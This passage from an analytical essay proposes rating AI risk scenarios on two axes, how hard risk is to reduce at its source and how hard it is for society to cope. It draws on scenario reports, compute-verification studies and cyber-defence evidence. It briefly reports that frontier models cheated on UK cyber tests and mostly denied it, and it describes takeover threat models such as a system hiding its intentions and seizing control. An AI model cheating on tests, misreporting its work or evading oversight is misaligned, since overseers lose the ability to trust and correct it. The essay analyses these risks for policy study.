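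The scenarios range so widely because experts disagree about what drives progress. Since 2010, developers have more than quadrupled the computing power behind leading models each year and increased the training data 2.6-fold, and performance has improved fairly predictably. But this trend is not guaranteed to continue. Some experts think that AI systems work mostly by sophisticated memorisation, in which case progress could reach a limit, while others point to evidence of real reasoning. Hobbs and colleagues, whose evidence runs to October 2025, conclude that they cannot rule out any of the four scenarios, and they assign no probabilities. The OECD reports that their work informed the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large international group of researchers.

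The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) is a narrower set of scenarios with two axes, AI progress and the development of workers' skills. In its most favourable scenario, very rapid progress coincides with widespread readiness to use AI. The skills axis is closer to adaptation than either of CFG's two axes, but it covers only jobs and not, for example, a hospital's ability to withstand a cyberattack.

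### Scenarios that differ by policy

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) base four scenarios on government responses to advanced AI and use the scenarios to organise about 400 research questions. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers human extinction the likely result of building superintelligence soon.

In Off Switch and Halt, countries build the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development, then use them for a global moratorium that could last decades. In US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide. Light-Touch resembles the present, with private companies facing little regulation. In Threat of Sabotage, countries slow one another down by threatening to disrupt rival projects.

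Barnett and Scher rate each scenario for four dangers. "Lock-in" means that harmful conditions become permanent, for instance under a stable global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

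The ratings depend on who has access to AI and how hard they are racing. A national project reduces misuse by limiting the spread of dangerous capabilities, but it also starts an arms race. Light-Touch lets capabilities spread, and Barnett and Scher doubt that defensive technology could keep up, because biological weapons seem much easier to build than to defend against. Threat of Sabotage requires a delicate balance in which AI projects are secure enough to keep out terrorists but not rival governments.

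Like the OECD's 2024 axes, these ratings already include a policy response, so they are not positions in the challenge space. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" among the drawbacks of their safest scenario, and a scale of challenges to mitigation would have to measure that difficulty. The ratings also depend on Barnett and Scher's view of the technology. Someone who expects alignment to be fairly easy could accept all four descriptions and still rate the national project's risk of losing control as low.

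Barnett and Scher favour Off Switch and Halt and consider the risk in the other three scenarios unacceptable. They also doubt that Light-Touch can last, because governments will want more control as AI gains military importance. Light-Touch is therefore better understood as an opening stage that could lead to one of the other scenarios.

### Single timelines

Some writers follow one path in much greater detail. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes how a fictional American company automates AI research and reaches superintelligence within a few years. It has two endings, one in which AI systems kill nearly everyone and another in which a small group of people gains enormous power. Its publisher, the AI Futures Project, says it was predicting that the race between companies would lead to one of these outcomes.

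*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes its main storyline, Plan A, as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". In this storyline, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, and humanity delays building it until 2040. The deal makes all AI research public, so countries can see what others are doing and enforce limits. Dozens of companies also catch up with the leaders. Countries deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", a computing version of nuclear deterrence.

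*AI 2040* recommends that governments adopt a plan and gives its authors' actual predictions of what would happen if they did, so it is a conditional forecast. In the climate framework's terms, it combines a storyline with a set of policy assumptions. It contrasts the plan with four others, which cover the main ways the United States could respond.

They chose this format to test their own proposal. They think most AI policy ideas prove unworkable when someone tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which the idea succeeds. The test is useful because it reveals missing steps, such as how inspectors would detect a secret AI project. But a proposal can pass it and still fail most of the time. If a plan needed ten independent steps and each had an 80% chance of working, all ten would work only about 11% of the time.

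A single timeline also gives one answer to questions that a set of scenarios can leave open. For example, the AI Futures Project expects the winner of an unrestricted race to have only a small lead, while CFG wrote scenarios both with and without a dominant developer. But a single timeline offers more detail. *AI 2040* comes with supplements on its economics, computing power and pace of AI progress, which give a modeller far more information than the Plateau does.

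### An inventory of routes to catastrophe

For a November 2026 inventory, researchers tried to collect the routes to existential catastrophe that others had already described, whereas scenario teams select a few futures. RBC-Ukraine, a news agency, reports that they screened 3,184 documents and kept 58. Each traced at least one complete path to human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation or a permanent dystopia. They found 95 routes and sorted them into eight families under three headings.

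The first heading covers storylines in which AI takes control of the future. A single uncontrolled system, several independent ones or a coordinated group can take control, or people can gradually hand over their decisions. The second covers storylines in which a few people hold the power, through either a totalitarian regime that AI supports or extreme inequality after workers lose their jobs. The third covers AI that makes people more destructive, through dangerous inventions or automated war.

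The inventory appears to come from a systematic review by the Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute. According to their project page, *Solving the Right Problem*, they searched academic databases and the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, and asked experts to suggest missing documents. To be included, a document had to develop either a threat model (an account of the causes and steps that lead to a catastrophe) or a scheme for classifying threat models. They excluded documents that only cited other people's threat models or that proposed safeguards against a threat they assumed.

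According to RBC-Ukraine, the researchers warn that the number of routes in a family does not show how likely that family is, and that their list is not exhaustive. The counts reflect what people have written about, and authors in a small field read one another's work. The inventory is more useful as a checklist. A scenario team could ask which of the eight families each of its worlds would make easier. Barnett and Scher's four dangers fit the families fairly well, with loss of control under the first heading, lock-in under the second, and misuse and war under the third.

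But the routes cannot replace storylines, because each is designed to end in catastrophe. Researchers studying adaptation also need cases in which the same chain of events begins but someone stops it partway, for example because a hospital had backups or a government noticed the danger in time.

### Comparing the sets

The table compares the three scenario sets that cover AI broadly, the four policy scenarios and the newer of the two timelines.

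| Source | What varies | Ends | Policy in the story | Likelihoods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations | Speed of progress and concentration of development | 2029 | Yes, as governments react to events | Calls its scenarios plausible |
| Government Office for Science | Six uncertainties | 2030 | None from the UK, some from elsewhere | Outside its scope |
| Hobbs and colleagues | AI capabilities | 2030 | Not among the things that vary | None assigned |
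| Barnett and Scher | Government response | No fixed year | Yes, it defines each scenario | Rate dangers within each scenario |
| AI Futures Project | One main path, contrasted with four other plans | 2040 | Yes, as a recommendation | Not its best guess |

The three broad sets all end by 2030 and treat the progress of AI as a central uncertainty, while the SSPs run for most of a century and leave out the hazard, climate change. A short horizon makes sense when the technology changes this quickly, but it limits what the storylines can show about adaptation. They can explore whether existing schools and welfare offices cope, but four or five years is probably too short to see the results of rebuilding them.

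Similar labels also refer to different amounts of progress. In the Government Office for Science's scenarios, AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks if progress "continues". Hobbs and colleagues use the same word for AI that can do a month of professional work on a computer but still struggles to learn continually and cope with complex real-world situations. It is unclear which AI is more capable. CFG acknowledges that it did not define its scales of speed and concentration precisely and that its scenarios' positions on them are approximate, so readers cannot match its "gradual" to a label in either of the other systems.

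The storylines also start at different points. The Plateau begins in mid-2025, when AI agents could do much less than they could a year later. According to measurements by METR, which evaluates AI systems, cited by the Government Office for Science, leading models in March 2024 had about a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person around 4 minutes. By February 2026, they had the same chance of completing tasks that take a person around 12 hours. A slowdown that began in 2025 would therefore leave the world with much weaker AI than one that began in 2026.

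A more basic obstacle is that some driving forces combine things that the two challenge axes would separate. The Government Office for Science uses "security" to cover both whether AI systems behave as intended and how effectively criminals exploit them. Developers have the most influence over the first, while the second depends heavily on how well everyone else has prepared. A low security score could therefore mean that mitigation has failed, adaptation has failed, or both.

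Open Frontier and "Decentralised mayhem" differ in how quickly AI advances, though a reader could take them for versions of the same future because both have widely available models and defences that cannot keep up. In Open Frontier, the harm comes even though progress has slowed, which suggests that AI not far beyond today's could overwhelm a badly prepared society. In "Decentralised mayhem", the harm follows a sudden leap in what AI agents can do, so it gives little indication of whether less advanced AI could do the same.

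## The first axis: what makes AI risk hard to reduce at its source

Several of the published storylines mix obstacles to mitigation with obstacles to adaptation, so rating them on two axes requires a clear boundary between the two. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) draws this boundary on a causal chain in which a developer creates a capability, the capability spreads to users, someone uses it in a way that could do harm, a first harm occurs, and further damage follows. In the paper's example, a criminal uses a new model to write deceptive emails, breaks into an arms manufacturer's computers and sells what he finds to a foreign state. Mitigation changes the first two steps, while adaptation takes those as given and acts on the later ones, for example by training the manufacturer's staff to recognise such emails.

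Bernardi and colleagues call the first kind of response "capability-modifying interventions" and use the word "mitigation" for it only when they compare it with climate policy. People in AI policy use "mitigation" for almost any measure that reduces risk. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes its work as developing and testing "risk mitigations", and even Bernardi and colleagues recommend that companies improve their "risk identification and mitigation". In this broad sense, a hospital's backup generator is also a mitigation, and the two axes would no longer be distinct. Scenario writers who borrow measures from policy documents therefore have to classify each measure by what it changes, whatever its label.

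### Four hard cases

Restrictions on open weights are the easiest of the disputed measures to classify. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. A ban on publishing them is mitigation because it changes who gets the capability, but it can also make adaptation harder. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that open models let users keep their data private and rely on a system that no provider can shut down. Under a ban, a hospital that used an open model to defend its network would lose that option.

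Refusal safeguards are harder to classify as mitigation or adaptation. A model trained to refuse requests for hacking help may still have the skill, so one could argue that its capability is unchanged. But Bernardi and colleagues count refusal training as capability-modifying, along with filters that block harmful requests. This makes sense if "capability" means what a user can obtain from the model. Under that definition, refusal training works as mitigation only while the safeguard holds, and small teams with access to the weights can often remove safeguards cheaply. A law that punishes the hacker is adaptation, because it changes neither the model nor access to it.

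With staged release, a company might give a model that is good at finding software flaws to security teams months before the public. Bernardi and colleagues list staged release as a way to control diffusion, but they later recommend it because it gives society more time to adapt. Withholding the model from everyone else is mitigation, and the repairs that the security teams make in the meantime are adaptation. A modeller would have to enter the two separately, because the delay only postpones the harm if defenders don't use it.

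Bernardi and colleagues are least consistent about alignment. They treat training a model to refuse harmful requests more often as a change to its development. But in discussing society's loss of control to AI decision-makers, they list work on making AI systems act as people wish as a defence, which is a form of adaptation. Alignment training fits better under mitigation because it changes the system itself, usually before anyone outside the company uses it. Having a person at a bank approve an AI system's decisions, by contrast, is adaptation. Alignment training could be excluded from mitigation on the grounds that it changes what a system tends to do and not what it can do, but this would also exclude refusal training. Neither kind of training counts as adaptation if adaptation means measures that leave the AI system unchanged.

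### Conditions and policies

A challenge to mitigation is a condition of the world, not a policy. The rating therefore depends on how easily inspectors could detect violations of a treaty limiting AI development, but not on whether such a treaty exists.

Policies already in force are hard to classify. Chinese companies have less computing power partly because the United States restricts chip exports. The climate framework excludes only new policies from its reference scenarios, which suggests including existing export controls and treating any tightening as a policy to test. Scenario writers would also need to give a cut-off date, because the rules keep changing. Since January 2026, for example, the United States has considered applications to sell China some advanced chips that it previously withheld.

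The climate framework identifies two sources of difficulty, high emissions without policy and a weak capacity to cut them, and AI has rough counterparts to both. The first three conditions in the table affect how quickly dangerous capabilities would spread if nobody intervened, and the other four affect how well developers and governments could intervene.

| Condition | Possible indicator | Mitigation is harder when |
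|---|---|---|
| Cost of a given capability | Yearly fall in the cost of training or running a model with a fixed test score | Costs fall quickly |
| Lag of open-weight models | Months until an open model matches a closed one | The lag is short |
| AI's contribution to AI research | Factor by which AI speeds up the whole research process | The factor is large |
| Leading developers | Number within a set distance of the best model, and the countries they are in | There are many, under different governments |
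| Rivalry between states | Size of state AI projects that aim to beat a rival | Governments fear that restraint will cost them the lead |
| Difficulty of alignment | How often models cheat or deceive in tests | Misconduct persists despite serious efforts to train it away |
| Ease of verification | Range of outside estimates of a country's computing power | The range is wide |

### How quickly capabilities spread

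The cost of reaching a given test score with AI has fallen about 13-fold a year over the past five years, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research at Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends. Roodman and Bye looked for the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five tests at different dates. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Costs fall fastest when a level of performance is new, at 75-fold a year, and slow to 4.7-fold a year after two years, so high prices limit access to a new capability only briefly.

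The rate also varies with the test, so a scenario team could reasonably use a range. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and about 3-fold on another.

These figures cover running a model. Bernardi and colleagues give an older example for training one. The computing needed to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years. A rule requiring a licence for every developer of models above a fixed level of capability would then cover a growing number of small organisations, which Bernardi and colleagues consider impractical and undesirable.

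A rule that applied only to the most advanced models would stay more manageable, because staying at the frontier is getting more expensive. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But the rule would stop covering a model with a dangerous capability once better models appeared, even though that capability would be no less dangerous.

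The lag of open-weight models roughly limits how long a company can keep a capability out of general circulation. For each major open model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days at its release a month earlier. Because the lag grows daily until a better open model appears, the lag at release is probably the steadier indicator. The real head start may be longer, because companies may reach these scores with private models first.

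General scores may also be a poor guide to a particular danger. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open models lag by 4 to 7 months in hacking and related skills, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a different index and a newer open model. Both estimates are longer than Raschka's figure for Kimi, but they suggest that withholding a model with a new hacking skill would keep that skill out of open models for little more than half a year.

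Being able to download a model doesn't mean being able to run it. Kimi K3, an earlier version, takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that running it takes at least eight top-end chips by one account and 64 or more by another. That rules out most individuals, though not companies or governments. Individuals can run smaller models, though, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card a year or less behind the frontier. A scenario about lone attackers should use this lag, while one about hostile states should use the shorter lag for the largest open models.

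Both indicators depend on how fast AI itself is improving. Suppose a regulator needs a year to study a new capability and write a rule for it. If AI triples the pace of AI research, the rule will arrive after as much progress as used to take three years. Likewise, a six-month lag would represent as much progress as 18 months did before, so the gap in capability can grow even if the lag stays the same. CFG's threshold for automated research is also a threefold speed-up, and it is based on what AI could do, even if developers aren't yet using that ability. That suits a measure of challenges, since a company could start using it at any time. The speed-up is hard to measure from outside a company, though. METR relied on Anthropic's internal data to estimate how much the company's progress had accelerated.

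### Whether anyone could hold them back

The number of leading developers depends on how far behind the top one a company can be and still count. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings based on people's votes between pairs of AI answers. In March 2026, four American companies (Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI) were within 25 points of one another, while China's Alibaba and DeepSeek were 54 and 79 points behind the leader. If the scale works like the chess ratings that inspired it, people prefer the leader's answer to DeepSeek's about 61% of the time. A 25-point cutoff therefore gives four developers under one government, and a 79-point cutoff gives six under two governments. The second count seems more useful for judging whether an agreement could work, although votes on chatbot answers are weak evidence of dangerous capabilities, and a count based on those capabilities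 would be better.

Rivalry between states is harder to measure. CFG's definition requires large projects on both sides, such as investments of over $10 billion or the nationalisation of AI companies. Spending can be measured, but a government may also build data centres for ordinary economic reasons, so it helps to ask what each side thinks it would lose by slowing down.

The computing gap suggests that the United States would lose little. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) summarises Epoch AI's November study of Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye estimate that it has as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common yardstick. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. They expect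 Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

But the American lead looks smaller in a comparison of models. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian-language ServerNews report, describes a study by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The study found that the United States had about 16 times as much computing power for training AI as China, yet the best Chinese models were only about six and a half months behind. An American official looking at the models might conclude that a seven-month pause would give away the lead. Whether it would depends partly on how Chinese developers keep up. The study credits distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If they rely heavily on American models for this, an American pause would slow them down too.

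Alignment methods play a role like that of clean energy in climate policy. When they work, developers can reduce the risk and still build the system. Otherwise, developers can only leave it unbuilt or keep it from users, and both options give up far more profit and benefit. Cheating in tests is one possible indicator of how hard alignment is. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that AISI gave cyber tasks to five leading models. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. This is good evidence that developers had not solved the problem by July 2026, but weaker evidence that the problem is hard, because they might not have put much effort into solving it. A low rate of cheating would also be ambiguous, since a model might have learned to hide it. The trend over several generations of models whose developers put in similar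 effort would be a better indicator.

Verification matters because a government will hesitate to restrain its own developers if it cannot tell whether its rival is doing the same. The Horinger study shows how much an outsider can learn without the other side's help. Epoch AI's researchers identified each building's cooling equipment from satellite images, worked out how much heat it could remove, and inferred a capacity of 286 megawatts for four buildings. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* adds that they found broadly similar figures for the site's electrical substation (304 megawatts) and backup generators (230 megawatts). They then used Huawei's estimated chip sales to work out which chips were inside. Their 90% interval for the computing power in operation runs from the equivalent of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, almost a fourfold range.

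National totals are even less certain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two independent estimates, one based on chip supply and the other on the computing Chinese models need. Both came to about 2.8 million H100s, but ChinaTalk is confident of this figure only to within an order of magnitude, mainly because of smuggling and rented computing abroad. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) found that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity, which includes ordinary computing, differed 15-fold.

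Rented computing makes an agreement especially hard to verify. The Institute for Progress expects China's remote access to foreign data centres to grow from the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Inspectors who counted every chip in China would miss all of this computing. They would also need to know what the chips were being used for, since the same ones can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions. An agreement could require cloud companies to identify their customers and let inspectors into data centres, so verification could be much better than satellite estimates suggest. But as training gets cheaper, a developer could eventually train a model above a fixed danger level at a site too small to attract attention.

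### Concentration pushes both ways

Some conditions make one AI risk easier to reduce and another harder. CFG argues that a developer with a clear lead would have more time to work on alignment and that governments would find it easier to intervene. With fewer developers, an agreement would need fewer signatures and inspectors would have fewer sites to watch. For the risk that terrorists obtain a dangerous model, a world with two developers presents a lower challenge to mitigation than one with twenty, other things being equal.

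If the risk is that a few people gain lasting control over everyone else, the same concentration is a large part of the hazard. The leading developer might also become powerful enough to resist the government meant to restrain it. Bernardi and colleagues list several benefits of open development, including more widely shared decision-making power, less market concentration and outside scrutiny. Breaking up the leading company or publishing its models would bring these benefits and so reduce the danger of concentrated power, but it would also make misuse harder to prevent.

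Climate researchers can use one mitigation axis because the main aim is always to cut greenhouse gas emissions. AI risks have no such common quantity, so a rating of "low" means little until the scenario's author names the risk. In the two-developer world, the challenge to mitigation could be low for misuse and high for the abuse of power. Even the misuse rating would depend on where the developers were. One law could cover two companies in the same country, but if they were in rival countries, the governments would need an agreement that each trusted the other to keep.

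## The second axis: what makes it hard for society to cope

Bernardi and colleagues distinguish three types of adaptation, one for each of the last three steps in their causal chain. Avoidance makes harmful use less common, defence stops that use from causing initial harm, and remedy limits the damage afterwards.

### One attack and three ways to limit it

In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist group uses AI to attack critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. The use is the attempted attack, and the initial harm is the blackout. The wider impact could include deaths, economic losses and even conflict between states.

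Avoidance can make an attack harder to attempt or leave the attacker worse off. For example, governments could agree to track and prosecute terrorist groups across borders, though these groups may fear retaliation less than a hostile state would. For defence, the grid's operator could use AI to find and repair flaws in its own software and share warnings with other operators. Remedies include backup power for hospitals, compensation for victims and regular drills in restarting the grid.

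The effects of these measures multiply. Suppose 100 groups consider an attack, the threat of prosecution deters half of them, and the operator's defences stop 90% of the rest. Five attacks then succeed. If the defences stop only 80%, ten succeed, and hospitals and engineers would have to halve the damage from each blackout to keep the total the same. A society with weak defences can therefore still cope, but its police and hospitals have more work to do.

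Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that analysts can describe the same events in several ways. If analysts treat the break-in as the initial harm instead of the blackout, catching an intruder already inside the system counts as a remedy, not a defence. Remedies and defences are both adaptation, so the choice doesn't move a scenario on the chart, but two teams comparing defences would first have to agree on the initial harm.

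Bernardi and colleagues call the capacity to adapt "resilience". A resilient society repeatedly identifies risks, chooses responses, carries them out and measures whether they worked. This can be slow even when the danger is clear. Governments took decades to act on smoking after its effects were widely understood. AI changes faster, and its role in a harm is often harder to trace.

As with climate, the axis has to measure exposure and vulnerability as well as resilience. A country with an excellent government could still face a high challenge if its hospitals, banks and water supply all relied on old software that nobody maintained.

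### Conditions that differ between worlds

The table turns these ideas into six conditions that a scenario team could rate.

| Condition | Possible indicator | Adaptation is harder when |
|---|---|---|
| Time to prepare | Months from a capability's first appearance to its wide availability | The time is short compared with what defenders need |
| Critical software | Days until half of affected systems have a repair for a serious flaw | Repairs spread slowly |
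| State capacity | Months from a credible warning to a working public response | Agencies lack staff, money or authority |
| Jobs and safety nets | Share of displaced workers in similar-paid work after a year; share of lost income that benefits replace | Both shares are low |
| Public trust | Share of people who would act on an official warning or accept an election their side lost | Few people believe accurate information |
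| Inequality between countries | Gap between the best- and worst-placed countries on the other indicators | The gap is wide |

Time to prepare fits awkwardly on this axis because the lag of open-weight models already counts on the mitigation axis. But the effect of the same lag differs between societies. Six months is plenty for a hospital that can repair its software in two weeks and far too little for one that needs two years. Comparing the lag with the time defenders need makes the indicator partly a measure of society and reduces the double counting.

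### What a head start achieved

Project Glasswing is a real example of such a head start. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, while withholding it from the public. Within a month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), these partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. In June the company extended access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

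Repairs were much slower, at least in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned this software itself and by 22 May had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Anthropic said the number fixed was low because it had only recently reported many of the flaws, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

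The count was still low two months later. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, found that Anthropic's public record listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes on 2 November, only 15 more fixes than in early September. VulnCheck goes too far in treating this as a staggering failure, because most of the findings are not yet public and the record appears to leave out the partners' repairs to their own products. The record also seems incomplete, since VulnCheck itself counted 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic.

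Organisations with paid staff and control over their own code did far better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic also reports that customers used one of its weaker, publicly available models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the world's internet traffic, went from about nine security reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. Finding flaws was therefore not the main constraint, so a scenario should specify who maintains critical software and whether they are paid.

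Much of this work still needs human judgement. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) looked at 27 published flaws. Of the eight that the model had rated critical, only one kept that rating after outside review. How dangerous a flaw is often depends on how people install the software and who can reach it, which is hard to tell from the code. A maintainer who fixed flaws in the order of the model's severity ratings would spend time on the wrong repairs.

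A repair also protects nobody until users install it. In October 2026, Linux developers changed four lines of code to fix a flaw that let an attacker take over some servers remotely, without logging in. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that about two weeks later, Ubuntu and Red Hat, two widely used versions of Linux, still lacked the fix. A security researcher had found about 2.1 million servers that accepted the relevant type of connection, and saw signs that others were already searching for them. Administrators could protect their servers by switching off the affected feature, but only if they knew about the flaw.

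In *AI makes finding open source flaws easier*, Kumari reports two studies that suggest such delays are normal. In one, organisations took an average of 55 days to fix serious flaws in their applications. In the other, flaws in components from outside suppliers had a half-life of 358 days, meaning half were still open after almost a year. If repairs continued at the steady rate implied by that half-life, and open-weight models caught up in hacking after AISI's lag of four to seven months, between two-thirds and four-fifths of these component flaws would still be open at that point. Organisations might hurry if they knew what was coming, and Anthropic says that patches have started to reach users faster.

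However, attackers may not need the whole lag. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. Open-source developers often leave such clues when they discuss or publish a repair, so the repair can start a race between attackers and users who haven't installed it.

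Nobody can say how many attacks Glasswing prevented. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws. The repairs may have come in time, attackers may have lacked comparable tools, or most of the flaws may never have been much use to them. We can't tell from the number alone which explanation is right, and each has different implications for a world in which everyone has such a model.

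### Proving that flaws are absent

In an October 2026 project, Anthropic and Theorem, a software verification company, tried to prove that certain kinds of flaws were absent from software, rather than searching for flaws one by one. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) explains that experts had long been able to do this by hand, but it took years, which made it impractical for most software.

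The researchers started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Because no such test can try every input, they turned each test into a precise statement that the program will finish without a crash, memory error or failed internal check for any input under 64 megabytes. Claude then wrote a proof of the statement, and a separate program called Rocq checked it. Users do not have to trust Claude's reasoning, but they still have to trust Rocq and the description of the computer the program runs on.

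EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) says the work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries (packages of code that other programs reuse). The proofs ran to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). Claude also found and patched flaws that ordinary tests had missed for years. RBC-Ukraine describes one in an image decoder that appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory.

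This is strong evidence that AI can greatly speed up one part of adaptation, but weaker evidence that software in use will soon be safe. The proofs assume programs that do one thing at a time on a modelled RISC-V processor running Linux, while most servers use other processors. Operators also still have to install the corrected versions, and the Linux repair stalled at that step.

A proof that a program never crashes also doesn't rule out logic bugs, in which the program runs smoothly but breaks a rule it should follow. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) gives the example of a chip's update process that could accept unverified software. In a test on 21 known logic bugs described in the article, Claude Mythos 5 found 11 from the source code alone, and 20 when researchers also told it which rule each program should follow.

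Much of the difficulty is therefore in knowing what a program should do. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, notes that someone has to write this down formally before an AI system can prove that the program complies. That is manageable for a library that decompresses files, but probably much harder for a hospital's record system, where some of the rules exist only as habits among the staff. A scenario in which AI verifies software quickly should still allow for slow progress in the institutions that depend on that software.

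### Governments, jobs and trust

Software repair is unusually easy to measure, but a scenario team could also measure state capacity by how long a government takes to respond to a credible warning. In July 2026, about three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the United States launched Gold Eagle, a programme to collect reports of software flaws and speed up repairs. That is quick for a government, although launching a programme does not mean the system works. Governments can also act in advance. Bernardi and colleagues mention that two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, invested in protecting infrastructure before AI tools for finding flaws had spread.

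The table gives two indicators for jobs because flexible labour markets and safety nets protect people in different ways. If AI replaces translators but creates other office jobs, retraining and easy hiring may be enough. But if it replaces most office work, people will have fewer jobs to move into, and benefits will matter much more. Timing also matters, because a good benefit system that takes five years to set up might arrive too late. Bernardi and colleagues warn that mass job losses could cause unrest that is harder to deal with than the early stages of automation would have been.

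Public trust affects all three types of adaptation, as the paper's example of election manipulation shows. Suppose someone uses AI to fake a recording of a candidate. Laws against election interference may deter the forger, and labels that trace where a recording came from can help voters recognise the fake. If many are still misled, a court could order a new vote, as courts in Germany and Malawi have done after flawed elections. But labels and new votes only help if people believe the labels and accept the court's decision. Widespread suspicion is also harmful, because a politician caught on a genuine recording can dismiss it as fake. A good indicator would therefore measure whether people believe accurate information, not just how trusting they are.

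### Inequality between countries

A global average would hide large differences in how well countries can cope. When the United Nations (2026) released the first report of its scientific panel on AI in July, its technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that the benefits of AI "land where institutions, skills and data already exist". Gill warned that in other places the same technology can displace workers and leave communities dependent on systems that others designed without them in mind.

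Software reduces this inequality in one respect. A repair to an open-source library is free to everyone, so a clinic in Malawi can benefit from work that an American company paid for. But the clinic needs someone to install the repair, and it may use old equipment that no longer receives updates. Shared repairs also cannot make up for a missing unemployment benefit or a weak electoral court. A scenario team should therefore give a range across countries, or rate groups of countries separately, especially for an unequal world like SSP4.

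### Harms that allow no adaptation

The main objection to this axis is that the worst harms may leave nobody with the power to adapt. For loss of control to AI systems, Bernardi and colleagues suggest that government agencies could remove harmful AI decision-makers from important posts, much as antitrust authorities intervene against companies. That works only while the agencies can overrule the systems. The paper also describes how people could lose that ability by turning to AI auditors when AI's work becomes too complex for them to check, which leaves them relying on AI for supervision as well.

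A permanent concentration of power presents the same problem. Courts, elections and a free press are the usual remedies for abuse, and a group with lasting control over a country would control those too. Resilience depends on learning from mistakes, which a society can't do if it can't recover from the first one. For anyone who shares Barnett and Scher's fear of extinction, a rating for cybersecurity and unemployment benefits leaves out most of what matters.

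The usual reply, which is correct within its limits, is that the axis still distinguishes scenarios for the remaining harms. Societies can recover from most cyberattacks, manipulated elections and job losses, and two countries facing identical AI could suffer very different amounts of damage. Those differences are worth studying even if a worse danger exists.

Adaptation can also reduce some harms before they become irreversible. If institutions hand over decisions to AI gradually, they could keep it out of certain roles until it has proved trustworthy, require human approval for major decisions, and protect employees who report problems. Some worlds would be better able to do this than others. These measures would help much less if a highly capable system hid its intentions and seized control suddenly, because nobody would have time to notice the trend and respond.

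As with mitigation, scenario teams should therefore rate each harm separately and state where no remedy exists. Bernardi and colleagues likewise warn that adaptation does not guarantee safety and should not free developers to take risks. A country that could restart its power grid within a day and support every displaced worker would deserve a "low" rating for blackouts and job losses. But it might be no better prepared than any other country for a sudden, permanent loss of control.

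## Placing storylines in the challenge space

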